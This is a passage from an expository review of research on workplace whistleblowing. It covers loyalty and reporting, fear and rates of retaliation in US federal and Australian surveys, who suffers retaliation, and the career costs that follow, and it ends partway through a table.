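Combining the two kinds of closeness could therefore have produced the earlier result, since employees may be more willing to report a peer because he has less power over them, regardless of how they feel about him. This probably isn't the full explanation, because the average effect across all of Batolas and colleagues' experiments was slightly negative (−0.21), whereas the 2005 analysis found a strong positive correlation. The effect of personal closeness also varied widely between experiments, while the effect of rank was consistent. At work the two effects often oppose each other, because people tend to make friends with colleagues of their own rank.

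Liking a wrongdoer may also affect reporting differently from identifying with a group that does wrong. Anvari (2018), in *An Integrated and Empirically Tested Social Psychological Model of Whistleblowing*, surveyed 228 people who had recently seen wrongdoing at work, about half of whom had reported it. How strongly they identified with the group responsible was unrelated to whether they had reported (a correlation of 0.01). In an earlier study by Anvari, however, friendship with the wrongdoers reduced intentions to report.

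### Wrongdoing for the organization's benefit

Some employees who are attached to their organization do wrong on its behalf. The management scholars Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham called this unethical pro-organizational behavior, meaning acts intended to help the organization that violate the law, social norms or ethical standards. At Volkswagen, for example, employees manipulated emissions data to protect the company's market position. Someone who would lie to customers for her employer is probably less likely to report a colleague who does so.

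Such behavior is more common under unethical leaders. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* (Harun and Mohd Taib, 2026) combined 20 results covering 6,892 people and found an average correlation of about 0.28, so leadership accounted for roughly 8% of the variation. Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that weaker results had gone unpublished. Many of the studies were surveys, so employees with looser standards may simply have ended up under similar leaders.

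*Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, a larger meta-analysis by Luan, Zhao and colleagues covering 20,957 people, lists identification with the organization and moral disengagement (finding reasons not to feel guilty) among the factors associated with this behavior. But helping the organization may not be the main motive. A manager who hides a product defect, for example, may be protecting his bonus as well as the company. *The role of self-interest in unethical pro-organizational behavior* (2024) found that the behavior had an average correlation of 0.33 with measures related to self-interest and only 0.09 with measures related to helping others.

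### When a mission excuses a wrong and when it exposes one

Belief in a mission can give an employee a reason to excuse wrongdoing or to report it. A nurse who knows that her charity's field office reports false vaccination figures may tell herself that the lie saves lives if it brings in donations that pay for more vaccines. But if the figures hide villages where no children received vaccines, her belief in the charity's purpose gives her a reason to report the lie.

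Anvari draws on a theory by the psychologist Dominic Packer that predicts how members of a group respond when its conduct conflicts with its standards. Members who identify strongly with the group tend to conform when the conflict seems small and to object when they think the conduct is seriously harmful. If they expect an objection to fail, they may comply while privately disagreeing. Members with weaker ties are more likely to leave, as some scientists on secret projects have done.

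This theory and the research on unethical pro-organizational behavior suggest when each response is likely. People can most easily use a mission to excuse a wrong that seems to advance it, that leaders approve of, and that mainly harms outsiders. Pressure to perform makes the excuse more tempting, because honest methods may seem too slow. The promised benefit also matters. If the nurse believes the donations will save 500 children, a false number in a spreadsheet may look trivial.

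Belief in the mission is more likely to prompt a report when the wrongdoing hurts the people the organization exists to help, or when a few insiders profit by undermining the mission. A plainly stated standard also helps, since the nurse can then present her report as a defense of what the charity promised. She is more likely to report internally if she thinks the charity's leaders still share that standard. If she thinks they have abandoned it, she may look for an outsider with power over them.

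Allegiance to a wider group can make the excuse less convincing. A nurse who also identifies with her profession has standards that the charity can't change. Across four studies, Anvari found that people who identified more strongly with a wider group, such as a profession or science as a whole, tended to report wrongdoing more or be more willing to report it (average correlation 0.23). Among the 228 people who had seen real wrongdoing, the correlation was 0.24. But when Anvari used a writing task to try to strengthen or weaken 425 people's identification with science before they read about a case of misconduct, their willingness to report barely changed. The task may have been too weak, or people who identify with a profession may report more for some other reason.

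### When many people know

When many people know about wrongdoing, each may be less likely to report it because they expect someone else to, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. But a larger group also contains more people who might report. If only one person knows about a fraud, they might have a 50% chance of reporting it. If ten people know and decide independently, a 7% chance for each gives about the same chance of at least one report. At 5% each, that chance falls to 40%.

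However, coworkers don't decide independently whether to object. Each can see that the others haven't objected and may conclude that the matter is minor or that objecting is dangerous. In a hierarchy, employees can also leave the responsibility to a leader who has condoned the wrongdoing.

Evidence on diffusion of responsibility in workplaces is thin, and some of it points the other way. If diffusion were the main influence, smaller work groups should report more, but Anvari cites survey data in which they reported less. Anvari attributes this to members of small groups feeling closer to one another. They may also be easier to identify if they report. Feeling responsible still seems important. Among Anvari's 228 observers, feeling responsible for stopping the wrong correlated at 0.55 with having reported it, although they answered afterward.

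People can also find it easier to speak up when others do, as students in the Palermo experiment did when they heard others refuse. A large group is harder for a government to prosecute than one person. In 2015 Australia made it illegal for health professionals to report abuses in its immigration detention centers. On the day the law took effect, more than 40 health workers and humanitarian staff disclosed abuses at one of the centers, according to Anvari.

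### Whether whistleblowers are the loyal ones

Some scholars argue that whistleblowers are often more loyal to the organization than colleagues who stay silent. Reporting can also serve a group's interests. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) cite experiments in which giving group members the chance to blow the whistle made them more cooperative and less selfish.

Anvari's review gives this argument some support. In the survey of internal audit directors discussed earlier, directors who were more committed to their organization were more likely to have reported wrongdoing. Several other studies found that whistleblowers performed better, were more satisfied with their jobs or held higher positions than silent observers. But some studies found no such differences, and high performers may report more because they have more influence.

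The fact that many whistleblowers were committed employees also doesn't show that commitment affects reporting, because many silent observers are committed too. If 80 of 100 observers are committed to their employer, and half of the committed and half of the uncommitted observers report, 40 of the 50 whistleblowers will be committed employees even though commitment made no difference.

The argument is more convincing for internal reports. Anvari suggests that commitment may encourage people to report inside the organization and discourage them from going outside. If so, studies that combine the two could find no effect. Trust seems to work in a similar way. In the federal data, each additional point in employees' ratings of their organization's fairness, on a five-point scale, raised the odds of reporting by about 13%. Among those who reported, it raised the odds of using only internal channels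 by about 17%. As in other surveys of organizational climate, bad experiences after reporting may hide part of the effect.

Committed insiders may therefore be more willing than most colleagues to report wrongdoing to a manager, but more reluctant to tell a journalist. Like other whistleblowers, they may still go outside the organization if it handles their report poorly.

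## Fear of retaliation and how often it happens

An employee who is sure of the facts and knows where to report them may still keep quiet because she fears retaliation. Employees who observe wrongdoing feel this fear before they decide whether to report, and some face retaliation afterward. Fear and retaliation don't always occur together. A person can be badly frightened in an agency that rarely punishes anyone, or report calmly and lose a promotion.

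### What counts as retaliation

Retaliation can be any harm done to someone for reporting, but American law is narrower. It bars federal managers from taking, withholding or threatening a "personnel action" because of a protected disclosure. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) lists 11 kinds of personnel action, including decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline, transfers, appraisals, pay and awards, as well as orders to undergo psychiatric testing.

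Much of what reporters describe is not on that list. Colleagues may stop talking to a reporter or leave her out of meetings (shunning). Her manager may start checking her timesheets line by line (scrutiny) or warn her that troublemakers don't last (intimidation). According to the MSPB, this treatment is generally legal. The boundary is unclear, though, because the list also includes any other significant change in duties or working conditions, and scrutiny becomes a personnel action when it leads to a poor appraisal.

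Australian researchers use a wider category. Brown and colleagues asked about "repercussions", which include stress and lost working time even if nobody intended them. In *Wheadon v NSW* (2001), an Australian court also held an employer liable for neglect. It ordered the New South Wales police service to pay A$664,270 in damages to an officer who had reported suspected corruption, because the service had failed to support him, protect him from harassment, investigate his allegation properly or assure him that he had done the right thing.

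### Whether fear keeps observers silent

In studies of intentions, people generally say they would be less likely to report wrongdoing if they expected retaliation. The evidence from people who actually observed wrongdoing conflicts. In their meta-analysis, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found no relationship between the threat of retaliation and actual reporting, while Oelrich found that fear mattered more in real cases than in imagined ones.

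In the 14 agencies that the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed in both 1980 and 1983, the share of silent observers who said that reporting was too risky rose from 20% to 37%. The share of observers who stayed silent hardly changed (70% and 69%), though it should have risen if fear were the main cause of silence. Among those who did report, the share who said nobody had identified them rose from 24% to 41%. Some frightened employees may therefore report anonymously instead of staying silent.

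Observers in the two surveys may have seen different kinds of wrongdoing, which weakens the comparison. Far fewer employees had seen wrongdoing in 1983, and among observers who stayed silent, the share who thought the matter too unimportant to report fell from 12% to 1%. If the wrongdoing in the second survey was more serious, it could have made people both more afraid and more determined to report.

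Reporting rates by length of service give some evidence about fear that doesn't depend on people's stated reasons. In 1983, 42% of observers with at least 30 years of federal service reported, compared with at most 31% in any group with shorter service. Many of the long-serving employees could retire, and the MSPB suggested that they had less to fear because they no longer depended on their jobs. But they probably also held more senior posts, and senior employees reported more often. Observers over 60 also reported less often than those in their fifties, though many of them could have retired too.

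According to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 33% of the observers who stayed silent in the 1992 survey said they had been afraid of retaliation at work. Half of all observers stayed silent, so this group made up about one observer in six. If fear was all that stopped them, removing it would have raised the reporting rate from 50% to roughly 67%. The true effect could be smaller, because respondents could choose several reasons and 59% thought nothing would be done. It could also be larger, because 28% said reporting was too great a risk, which was a separate answer, and some of them may not have also chosen retaliation.

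### Fear in the federal government in 2025

In 2010, 42% of federal employees felt they could disclose wrongdoing without making their lives harder. In a more recent survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, only 22.5% of respondents felt sure they could report suspected violations of laws or rules without retribution.

The Partnership ran this survey in November and December 2025, after the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, had canceled its own annual survey. It received 11,083 responses from 30 large and midsize agencies. The Partnership warns against comparing the results with those of the official surveys. It lacked the government's employee rosters and full demographic data, so it made the questionnaire available to all federal employees instead of drawing a random sample. People angry about that year's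 staff cuts may have been more eager to respond, while the most frightened may not have responded. The Partnership weighted the responses in much the same way as the official survey, but weighting by known characteristics can't fully correct for differences in mood.

The comparison with the MSPB's 42% is also unreliable, because both the questions and the samples differ. The new figure doesn't mean that the other 77.5% expected retribution, since some may have been unsure. It is good evidence that many federal employees were afraid to report in late 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how much fear had grown.

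### How many reporters say it happened

The MSPB usually measures retaliation by the share of identified whistleblowers who say they suffered reprisal or were threatened with it. That share rose sharply between 1983 and 1992 and then stayed level, but the questionnaire also changed.

| Survey | Reprisal or threat | Who counted as a reporter | Forms of reprisal listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 20% | Anyone who reported to an individual or group | Eight job-related forms, such as demotion, plus "other" |
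| 1983 | 24% | As before, but informal talk with family or coworkers expressly did not count | The same eight, plus "other" |
| 1992 | 37% | People could name family, friends and coworkers as recipients | Added shunning, harassment, denial of an award, firing and fitness-for-duty exams |
| 2010 | 36% | As in 1992 | As in 1992 |

The different set of agencies explains little of the first change, from 20% to 24%. In the 14 agencies that both surveys covered, the figure rose from 20% to 23%. That rise could be due to chance, since only 244 people from those agencies answered the question in 1983.

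The jump to 37% is harder to interpret. The longer list of reprisals is a more likely cause than the counting of people who told only a relative, since those people were unlikely to suffer reprisal and should have lowered the rate. Respondents first said whether they had suffered reprisal and then chose its forms from the list, but on a paper questionnaire they could read the list before answering. An employee whose coworkers had stopped speaking to her might have answered "no" in 1983 and "yes" in 1992.

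In 1993 the MSPB attributed the increase to subtler forms of reprisal, but two of the three most common forms in 1992 were shunning and verbal harassment, which were not on the 1983 list. The change in the list may not explain the whole increase, because poor appraisals were on both lists and, by the MSPB's account, the share of victims who received one rose from 21% to 47%. But only about 55 people described reprisals in 1983, so the rise in poor appraisals is uncertain.

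The 1992 and 2010 figures are much easier to compare because the wording was the same. They suggest that changes in law and training over those 18 years did little to reduce retaliation against identified reporters.

Even within one survey, the measured rate of retaliation depends on whether threats are counted. In 2010, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked employees who had been identified as reporting wrongdoing what had happened to them as a result. Of these, 21.6% said they had suffered reprisal and 13.3% said they had been threatened with it. Some people chose both answers, so the share who chose either was at most 34.9% and may have been much lower. The most common answer, given by 44%, was that nothing had happened to them. Only 7% said management had given them credit.

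### One survey, three rates

The share of people who suffer retaliation depends heavily on which people are in the denominator. The MSPB's 2010 results show this if we apply them to an imaginary workforce of 10,000:

| Step | Share of the previous group | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Saw wrongdoing in the past year | 11.1% | 1,110 |
| Told someone | 65% | 722 |
| Became known as the source | 42.5% | 307 |
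| Perceived reprisal or a threat | 36.2% | 111 |

The same 111 people who suffered retaliation are about 1.1% of all employees, 15% of reporters and 36% of identified reporters. An agency could accurately cite the first figure, and a whistleblower group the last. The first is small mainly because most employees saw no wrongdoing, so it is a poor measure of the risk of reporting.

For an employee deciding whether to report, the other two figures are more useful. The 36% figure is the better guide if she is certain that management will find out who she is, and 15% is closer if she has an average chance of staying unidentified. The 15% is probably too low, because it counts as reporters people who told only relatives, friends or coworkers. In Dungan and colleagues' analysis of the same survey, about a quarter of those who had told anyone had not told someone clearly able to act. If none of that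 quarter suffered reprisal, the rate among the rest was about 21%.

The rates for all employees and for all reporters also depend on the assumption that unidentified reporters escaped retaliation. The MSPB made the same assumption, but a manager can punish someone they only suspect of reporting.

### What retaliation consists of

The table covers people who said they had suffered reprisal or been threatened with it, and shows what forms it took. They could choose more than one form.

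| Form | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by coworkers or managers | 48.8% | 63.5% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Denial of award | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| Denial of training | 19.0% | 39.8% |
| Denial of promotion | 18.5% | 38.9% |
| Transfer to a job with less desirable duties | 22.9% | 29.1% |
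| Demotion | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Suspension | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| Move to another location | 5.2% | 13.7% |
| Firing | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| Compulsory fitness-for-duty exam | 1.6% | 6.1% |

The two most common forms of retaliation in 2010 are also the hardest to challenge in court, because neither is normally a personnel action. Most of the other forms are personnel actions, but many depend on a manager's judgment, so a supervisor can give an employee a low rating for "teamwork" without mentioning her report of wrongdoing.

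Retaliation also tends to come without warning. In 2010, half of these respondents had received a poor appraisal, but only 11% said anyone had threatened them with one.

The share of identified reporters who perceived reprisal stayed level between 1992 and 2010, but those who perceived it described more of it. If the percentages in each column share the same base, the average victim experienced just under three of these forms in 1992 and more than four in 2010. Formal punishments also became more common, which doesn't fit the MSPB's 1993 suggestion that managers were turning to methods they could more easily get away with. Only about 400 people described reprisals in 2010, so each percentage could be off by about five points, but several of the increases are much larger than that.

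### Higher rates in other surveys

Some other surveys give higher rates, largely because they cover different things. In Brown's survey in Australia and New Zealand, 42% of reporters said that management or colleagues had treated them badly. In the first Australian study, a little over a fifth of people who had reported public-interest wrongdoing said the same. But the second survey also included personal grievances such as bullying. A third of its reporters had raised only grievances, and nearly half had raised both grievances and public-interest concerns. Grievances often involve quarrels with a manager, so the difference doesn't show that treatment became worse.

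Brown's team also found that 82% of reporters had experienced at least one repercussion. This figure includes more than retaliation, since the most common repercussion was stress from the wrongdoing or the reporting process, which people can feel even if their managers do nothing wrong. On a scale from 1 (no repercussions) to 5 (a great deal), reporters averaged about 2, or "a little". Formal repercussions, such as disciplinary action or the loss of a promotion, affected 49% of reporters.

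Company employees have reported even higher rates of retaliation. In ECI's Global Business Ethics Survey, 79% of Americans who had reported misconduct said in 2020 that they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. The size of that increase is a reason to treat the 79% figure with caution, since the federal rate had barely changed in 18 years.

### Whether reporters overstate retaliation

All these rates depend on what reporters believe about other people's motives, and some reporters must be mistaken. A manager may have planned a poor appraisal before the report, or had a good reason for it that she never explained. In the 2010 data, about 18% of identified reporters (half of 36%) received a poor appraisal that they considered a reprisal. If 5% of identified reporters would have received a poor appraisal anyway, more than a quarter of those who saw theirs as a reprisal could be wrong.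 The MSPB also notes that employees may use "whistleblowing" and "retaliation" more broadly than the law does.

People other than the reporters, however, describe much the same problem. Managers and governance staff in Brown's survey said the reporter had been treated badly in 34% of the cases they described, not far below the 42% that reporters gave for their own. The two groups weren't describing the same cases, but managers had a reason to understate the problem because reporters had more trouble with management than with colleagues. The MSPB also asked the offices of federal inspectors general how they would advise someone they cared deeply about who asked whether to make a disclosure to such an office. Many said they would encourage it, but most added a warning about possible consequences, especially retaliation.

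Surveys also miss some retaliation. An employee may never learn that her manager kept her off a shortlist, and a questionnaire about the past 12 months can't record a promotion she is denied next year. Unlike the federal surveys, Brown's included some people who had since left the organization. About a quarter of its respondents who had reported wrongdoing described what happened at a previous employer.

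The federal 36% therefore probably overstates illegal retaliation, because it includes shunning, misunderstandings and reports that the law doesn't protect, but it may well understate all the harm that identified reporters suffer. Legal records are a poor way to settle the matter because few people file. In 2010, only 9% of those who perceived reprisal or a threat complained to the Office of Special Counsel, and 4% filed an action with the MSPB.

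Even an accurate retaliation rate would cover only the people who reported, and observers who stayed silent may have faced a higher risk. Suppose that 60 of 100 observers have fair-minded managers and a 10% risk of retaliation, while the other 40 have vindictive managers and a 60% risk. If everyone judges the risk correctly and only the first group reports, a survey will find a retaliation rate of 10%, even though the average risk for all 100 was 30% and the silent observers had good reason to be afraid.

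## Which whistleblowers suffer retaliation

Nearly two thirds of identified reporters in the 2010 federal survey perceived no reprisal or threat. The main explanation for who does suffer retaliation is power, which in this theory comes from dependence. An organization depends on people who supply something it needs and can't easily get elsewhere. Drawing on the organization theorist Jeffrey Pfeffer, Near and Miceli applied this idea to whistleblowing in 1985 and to retaliation in 1986. The theory predicts that an organization will punish a reporter it can easily replace when it can't easily do without the wrongdoing or the wrongdoer. Suppose a warehouse clerk reports that the company's best salesman bribes customers. The company can hire another clerk within a week, but losing the salesman could cost it a third of its revenue. If the clerk reports another clerk for theft, the company has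 no such reason to retaliate.

A rival view is that retaliation expresses moral anger. Colleagues may feel that the reporter has betrayed them or is showing off her principles. Nancy Rothbard, a management scholar at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that people often see moral objectors as selfish, self-righteous and disruptive. The two views make different predictions:

| Circumstance | If retaliation protects something the organization needs | If retaliation expresses anger at disloyalty |
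|---|---|---|
| The organization profits from the wrong | More retaliation | Little difference |
| The wrongdoer is senior | More | More only if people feel loyal to the wrongdoer |
| The reporter is hard to replace | Less | As much or more, because people expected loyalty from her |
| The reporter goes outside | More if the report does greater damage, less if outsiders can protect her | More |
| Who retaliates | Mostly managers | Colleagues too, even those with nothing to lose |

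Both motives seem to exist. In an online experiment by Rothbard and Timothy Kundro, a fictitious teammate refused to continue a brainstorming task because it might lead to plagiarism. Some participants scolded the teammate, and one wrote, "You are a petulant little child." These participants had almost nothing to protect, so dependence can't explain their reaction.

Real victims, however, mostly blame managers. In *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, 93 people who had suffered deliberate harm said who was mainly responsible, and could name more than one group. Senior managers were named by 74%, supervisors by 53%, and colleagues at the victim's own level by 25%. In 65% of cases only managers were involved, and in 7% only coworkers. This fits the power explanation, although managers also have more ways to act on their anger.

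### The wrong and the wrongdoer

A. J. Brown and Jane Olsen's chapter in the same book compares whistleblowers in the Australian public service who felt mistreated after reporting with those who did not. The table shows how much each circumstance multiplied the odds of mistreatment, after the researchers accounted for the others. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10% chance of mistreatment to about 34%.

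| Circumstance | Odds of mistreatment by managers | Odds of mistreatment by coworkers |
|---|---|---|
| The investigation went outside the organization | × 4.7 | No clear link |
| Nothing improved after an investigation | × 4.1 | × 3.2 |
| The wrong was directed at the reporter | × 3.5 | No clear link |
| The wrongdoer ranked above the reporter | × 2.7 | No clear link |
| The wrong was more serious | × 1.8 | × 3.5 |
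| The wrong was more frequent | × 1.5 | No clear link |
| More than one person took part | No clear link | × 2.8 |
| The reporter's work group had fewer than 20 people | No clear link | × 2.1 |

People who reported serious wrongdoing faced a higher risk of retaliation from both groups, especially from coworkers. Brown and Olsen suggest that serious allegations provoke coworkers because the accused have more to lose. They had thought the opposite pattern possible, since coworkers might share the reporter's alarm about a serious matter and resent a petty complaint.

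The evidence for this part of the power theory is indirect, because none of these circumstances directly measures how much the organization depended on the wrongdoing. Frequent wrongdoing by several people may be part of how an office works, or it may be a habit the office could easily stop.

The wrongdoer's rank is a better test, and it predicted mistreatment by managers but not by coworkers, as the theory would suggest. Many whistleblowers face this risk. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) analyzed the records of a British advice line for whistleblowers and found that 72% of wrongdoers ranked above the caller. The psychologists Lilia Cortina and Vicki Magley, whose 2003 study examined retaliation against people who speak up about mistreatment, also found that powerful people were responsible for a disproportionate share of rude behavior, according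 to the University of Michigan's *Rudeness at work*. Employees who object to such behavior are therefore often accusing someone who can easily hurt them again.

### The reporter's rank and value

Evidence is mixed on whether senior and valued employees suffer less retaliation, as they should if an organization's dependence on reporters protects them. Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982), in *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation*, questioned people who had filed complaints of employment discrimination. Organizations were more likely to retaliate against complainants they valued for their age, experience or education, and against those whose cases lacked public support.

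The result about public support fits the power theory, but the result about valued employees seems to contradict it. The theory could explain the second result if experienced employees are more dangerous because people believe them. But if it can explain both why organizations spare valued employees and why they punish them, it predicts little about rank until someone measures dependence and threat separately. The moral-anger view offers a simpler explanation, that people feel more betrayed by a valued colleague.

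In the British advice-line records, seniority offered little protection. Among callers who described how management had responded to their first report, 35% of managers had lost their jobs, compared with 23% of unskilled workers. Only 3% of the managers had received support. Three of the seven executives had received support, but seven people are too few to show that executives are safe. Managers may also be more likely to accuse someone powerful, and senior employees aren't always harder to replace. A company might find a new regional manager more easily than a technician who understands its oldest machines.

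Rank may also matter for reasons unrelated to dependence. In *When are do-gooders treated badly?*, Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) argue that people expect those with legitimate power to object to unethical conduct and those without it to comply, so a junior employee who objects is stepping out of her role. The researchers tested social sanctions against objectors in several studies, including a laboratory experiment with a virtual team that measured participants' behavior as well as their intentions. If they are right, a finding that rank protects reporters would not by itself support the dependence theory.

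### The 2008 military study

*Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg, Miceli and colleagues, 2008) is the most detailed study of rank and gender. It surveyed one US military organization in the Midwest with 9,900 employees, about two thirds of them civilians and the rest on active duty. Of these, 3,288 (33%) responded. About 1,200 respondents (37%) had seen wrongdoing in the previous year. Wrongdoing included theft, waste, mismanagement, safety problems, sexual harassment and illegal discrimination.

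According to INFORMS, the society that published the study, the most common forms of retaliation were poor appraisals (15%), closer scrutiny (14%), verbal harassment or intimidation (12%), shunning by coworkers (11%) and denial of information needed for the job (10%). INFORMS presents these as shares of the people who suffered retaliation, but the figures are so low that they may be shares of everyone who reported wrongdoing.

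Women perceived more retaliation than men. Using structural equation modeling, which estimates several relationships at once, the researchers found that a lack of support from others predicted retaliation against both sexes. The other predictor for men was having little power in the organization. Power made no significant difference for women, and Marcia Miceli, one of the researchers, said that even a woman with significant power "still wasn't protected". The other predictors for women were the seriousness of the wrong and whether it affected them directly.

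In *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?*, Kundro and Rothbard found a similar pattern in four studies, one of which used existing data on 33,715 people. They argue that observers see powerful women who object as lacking self-control, meaning unable to restrain a selfish impulse for the good of the group. In the brainstorming experiment, the fictitious teammate was called Kevin or Kate and had high or average power. When the teammate only called the task immoral, participants reacted less harshly only to the powerful Kevin. When the teammate explained that plagiarism could hurt the platform and its workers, participants retaliated less against the others too. Women retaliated against powerful women as much as men did.

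The experiment supports the military finding because the researchers controlled the teammate's name and power. But a rude message from a stranger is much milder than a lost promotion. The gender difference also doesn't appear in every study. Brown and Olsen describe a 1999 analysis of US federal employees in which whistleblowers who suffered retaliation did not reliably differ from other whistleblowers in gender, race, age, pay or length of service.

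Which factors predict retaliation also depends on the analysis. The same four researchers' 2004 paper on a military base probably used the same survey as their 2008 paper, but in it only gender predicted reprisals. The 2008 results on support, rank and seriousness therefore need confirmation from other organizations.

### Support and proof

Lack of support is one of the most consistent predictors of retaliation. In the 1999 federal analysis, whistleblowers who suffered retaliation felt less supported by managers and supervisors than other whistleblowers did, but no less supported by coworkers. Support from managers may matter more because they control appraisals and transfers, or because a supportive manager can restrain a hostile one.

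The link between lack of support and retaliation is partly a matter of definition. If a whistleblower's colleagues stop speaking to her, a survey may record their silence as both. The finding would be more useful if it referred to the support she had before she reported, but these surveys did not measure that.

Whistleblowers seem to predict their coworkers' reactions better than management's. In an Australian survey of 213 people who had reported wrongdoing, those who remembered expecting more support from coworkers had received better treatment from them (a correlation of 0.38). Expectations of management support were unrelated to how management treated them (0.04). Whistleblowers work with their colleagues every day, but they may not know which managers already knew about the wrongdoing and let it continue.

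Weak evidence may increase the risk of retaliation by leaving the reporter without official backing. In Brown and Olsen's analysis, reporters fared much worse with both managers and coworkers if nothing improved after an investigation. Brown and Olsen suggest that a reporter whose claim officials don't confirm becomes "fair game". But whether anything improved is an imperfect measure of the strength of the evidence. Managers who want to punish a reporter may also obstruct the inquiry, so a well-documented case can end without any improvement. Reporters disappointed by the result may also judge their treatment more harshly.

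### Whether going outside makes retaliation worse

External reporting was the strongest predictor of mistreatment by managers in the Australian analysis, and Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's 2005 meta-analysis also linked it to more retaliation. Organizations may punish people for exposing them to outsiders, but retaliation may also lead people to report externally. That could produce the same correlation even if external reports provoked no retaliation.

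Suppose 100 employees report internally and managers punish 30 of them. Half of those 30 then go to a regulator, as do 7 of the 70 who weren't punished. A later survey would find that 68% of the external reporters (15 of 22) had been punished, compared with 19% of those who reported only internally (15 of 78), even though all the punishment came before any external report.

Several studies suggest that this order is common. In the British records, 90% of 868 people raised their concern internally first, and 9% went to an outsider first. The share of reports going outside rose to 24% at the second attempt and 36% at the third. Of those who described management's response to their first attempt, 29% had already lost their jobs. Since nearly all first attempts were internal, many of these people were probably out of work before any outsider knew of the problem.

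Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that dismissal and other formal punishments became more common as people kept reporting, but they found no convincing evidence that people who told a regulator were treated differently from those who told someone else. Their data come from calls to an advice line, and callers are an unusual group because people whose first report succeeded have little reason to call. The records are still valuable because advisers noted events in order, often over several calls.

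Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe's 1999 study, based on interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers, describes how retaliation can lead people to report outside their organization. Many did not think of themselves as whistleblowers when they first told a manager about a problem. They considered going to outside authorities only after raising it internally twice, and management's attempts to discredit or punish them often turned them into determined opponents. In the military study, women were also more likely to report again externally if they had suffered retaliation, but there was no such link for men.

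*Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, an India Environment Portal interview about Rothschild and Miethe's research, reports that some 84% of external reporters had lost their jobs or had to resign or retire, compared with 69% of internal reporters. Harsher treatment of external reporters may not explain the whole gap, since some of them may have gone outside the organization because they had already lost their jobs. Both percentages are also far too high to apply to whistleblowers generally, because many participants came from a list of people who had asked a support group for advice.

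A 1998 study by Terry Dworkin and Melissa Baucus examined 33 legal cases in which employers had fired whistleblowers. External reporters suffered more extensive retaliation, but they also tended to stay in their jobs for a while after reporting, whereas employers tended to dismiss internal reporters immediately. An employee who stays for another year can be given a poor appraisal, transferred and shunned for months before she is dismissed, which can't happen to someone who has to leave on the first day. Some of the external reporters had complained internally first. Because everyone in the sample had lost their job, the study can't show whether reporting externally makes dismissal more likely.

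An external report can still provoke punishment. A manager who ignored an internal complaint may become vindictive when a regulator calls, and employees who go straight to an outsider may anger managers by skipping the usual channels. The existing correlations probably exaggerate this effect, but estimating its size would require the dates of each report and reprisal.

### Which risks managers can foresee

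In a later survey in Australia and New Zealand, Brown looked for early warning signs of retaliation in 2,373 cases described by reporters and 675 described by managers and governance professionals. In both sets, the two strongest predictors of mistreatment by management were the wrongdoer's seniority and poor confidentiality. Mistreatment was also more likely when a report combined a matter of public interest with a personal grievance. According to managers and governance professionals, 54% of reporters in these mixed cases were mistreated, compared with 34% across all cases.

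A reporter's earlier conflicts with management, employment disputes and disciplinary proceedings did not significantly predict mistreatment by management in the cases that managers and governance professionals described, although an earlier conflict with colleagues did predict mistreatment by colleagues. Brown's team suggests that organizations mishandle mixed reports by treating them only as grievances, which can lead them to choose the wrong kind of investigation or reveal the reporter's name.

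Employers rarely look for these warning signs. Only 8% of reporters knew of any assessment of the risks to them. Reporters rated their treatment by management from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the average was 3.8 where someone had assessed the risks as soon as the report arrived, compared with 2.5 where nobody had. Much of this gap may exist because considerate managers are more likely to assess risks. Together, the warning signs accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how management treated reporters.

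### When victims describe both cause and effect

Hindsight can distort these findings, as it does the surveys of why people report, because most of the studies rely on whistleblowers to describe both the retaliation and its supposed causes. An employee who has lost a promotion may remember the wrongdoer as more powerful and her colleagues as less supportive than they seemed when she reported.

Brown's two sets of cases allow a partial check of reporters' accounts against those of managers and governance professionals. Confidentiality and the wrongdoer's seniority mattered in both. The seriousness of the wrongdoing predicted mistreatment by management in reporters' accounts but was not a significant predictor in the others, which suggests that hindsight may inflate its effect. Reporters also seemed better protected when more people reported the same wrong, but this effect too was significant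 only in reporters' accounts. The second set had fewer cases, however, so weak effects were harder to detect.

A whistleblower's sex doesn't depend on hindsight, so retaliation can't have caused the gender difference in the military study. But women there may have reported different wrongs or accused more powerful people than men did. To separate these explanations from an effect of sex itself, a study would need to compare men and women who reported similar wrongs by people of similar rank.

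## Careers, money and health after reporting

Surveys of retaliation usually cover the past year, but a dismissal or a lawsuit can affect a whistleblower for much longer. It may do lasting harm to her employment and earnings, use up her savings and free time as she pursues the case, or damage her physical and mental health. These harms don't always occur together. A whistleblower may keep her salary but spend her savings on a lawyer, or find a better job and still sleep badly.

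Most long-term studies cover people who lost their position, so they are a poor guide to what happens to everyone who reports. If 100 people report wrongdoing and ten lose their jobs and, on average, £25,000 a year in income, while the rest lose no income, the average loss for all 100 is £2,500 a year. If 50 lose their jobs instead, the average is £12,500. A study of only those who lost their jobs would find an average loss of £25,000 in both cases. To estimate the average for everyone who reports, researchers also need to know how many lost their jobs and what happened to the rest.

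### People who lost their position

The most detailed study of costs is *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, by Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell. They interviewed 58 whistleblowers in 2017 and 2018 and surveyed 92, most of them in the United States and Britain. All had left the role they held when they reported, though some had moved to another post in the same organization. Not everyone answered every survey question, but employers had dismissed 63% of the respondents, and 28% had resigned. Many had also been demoted.

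| Subject | People who gave details | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 60 | 40 earned less than before, 9 about the same and 11 more |
| Legal costs | 40 | 23 spent over £10,000, including 10 who spent over £100,000 |
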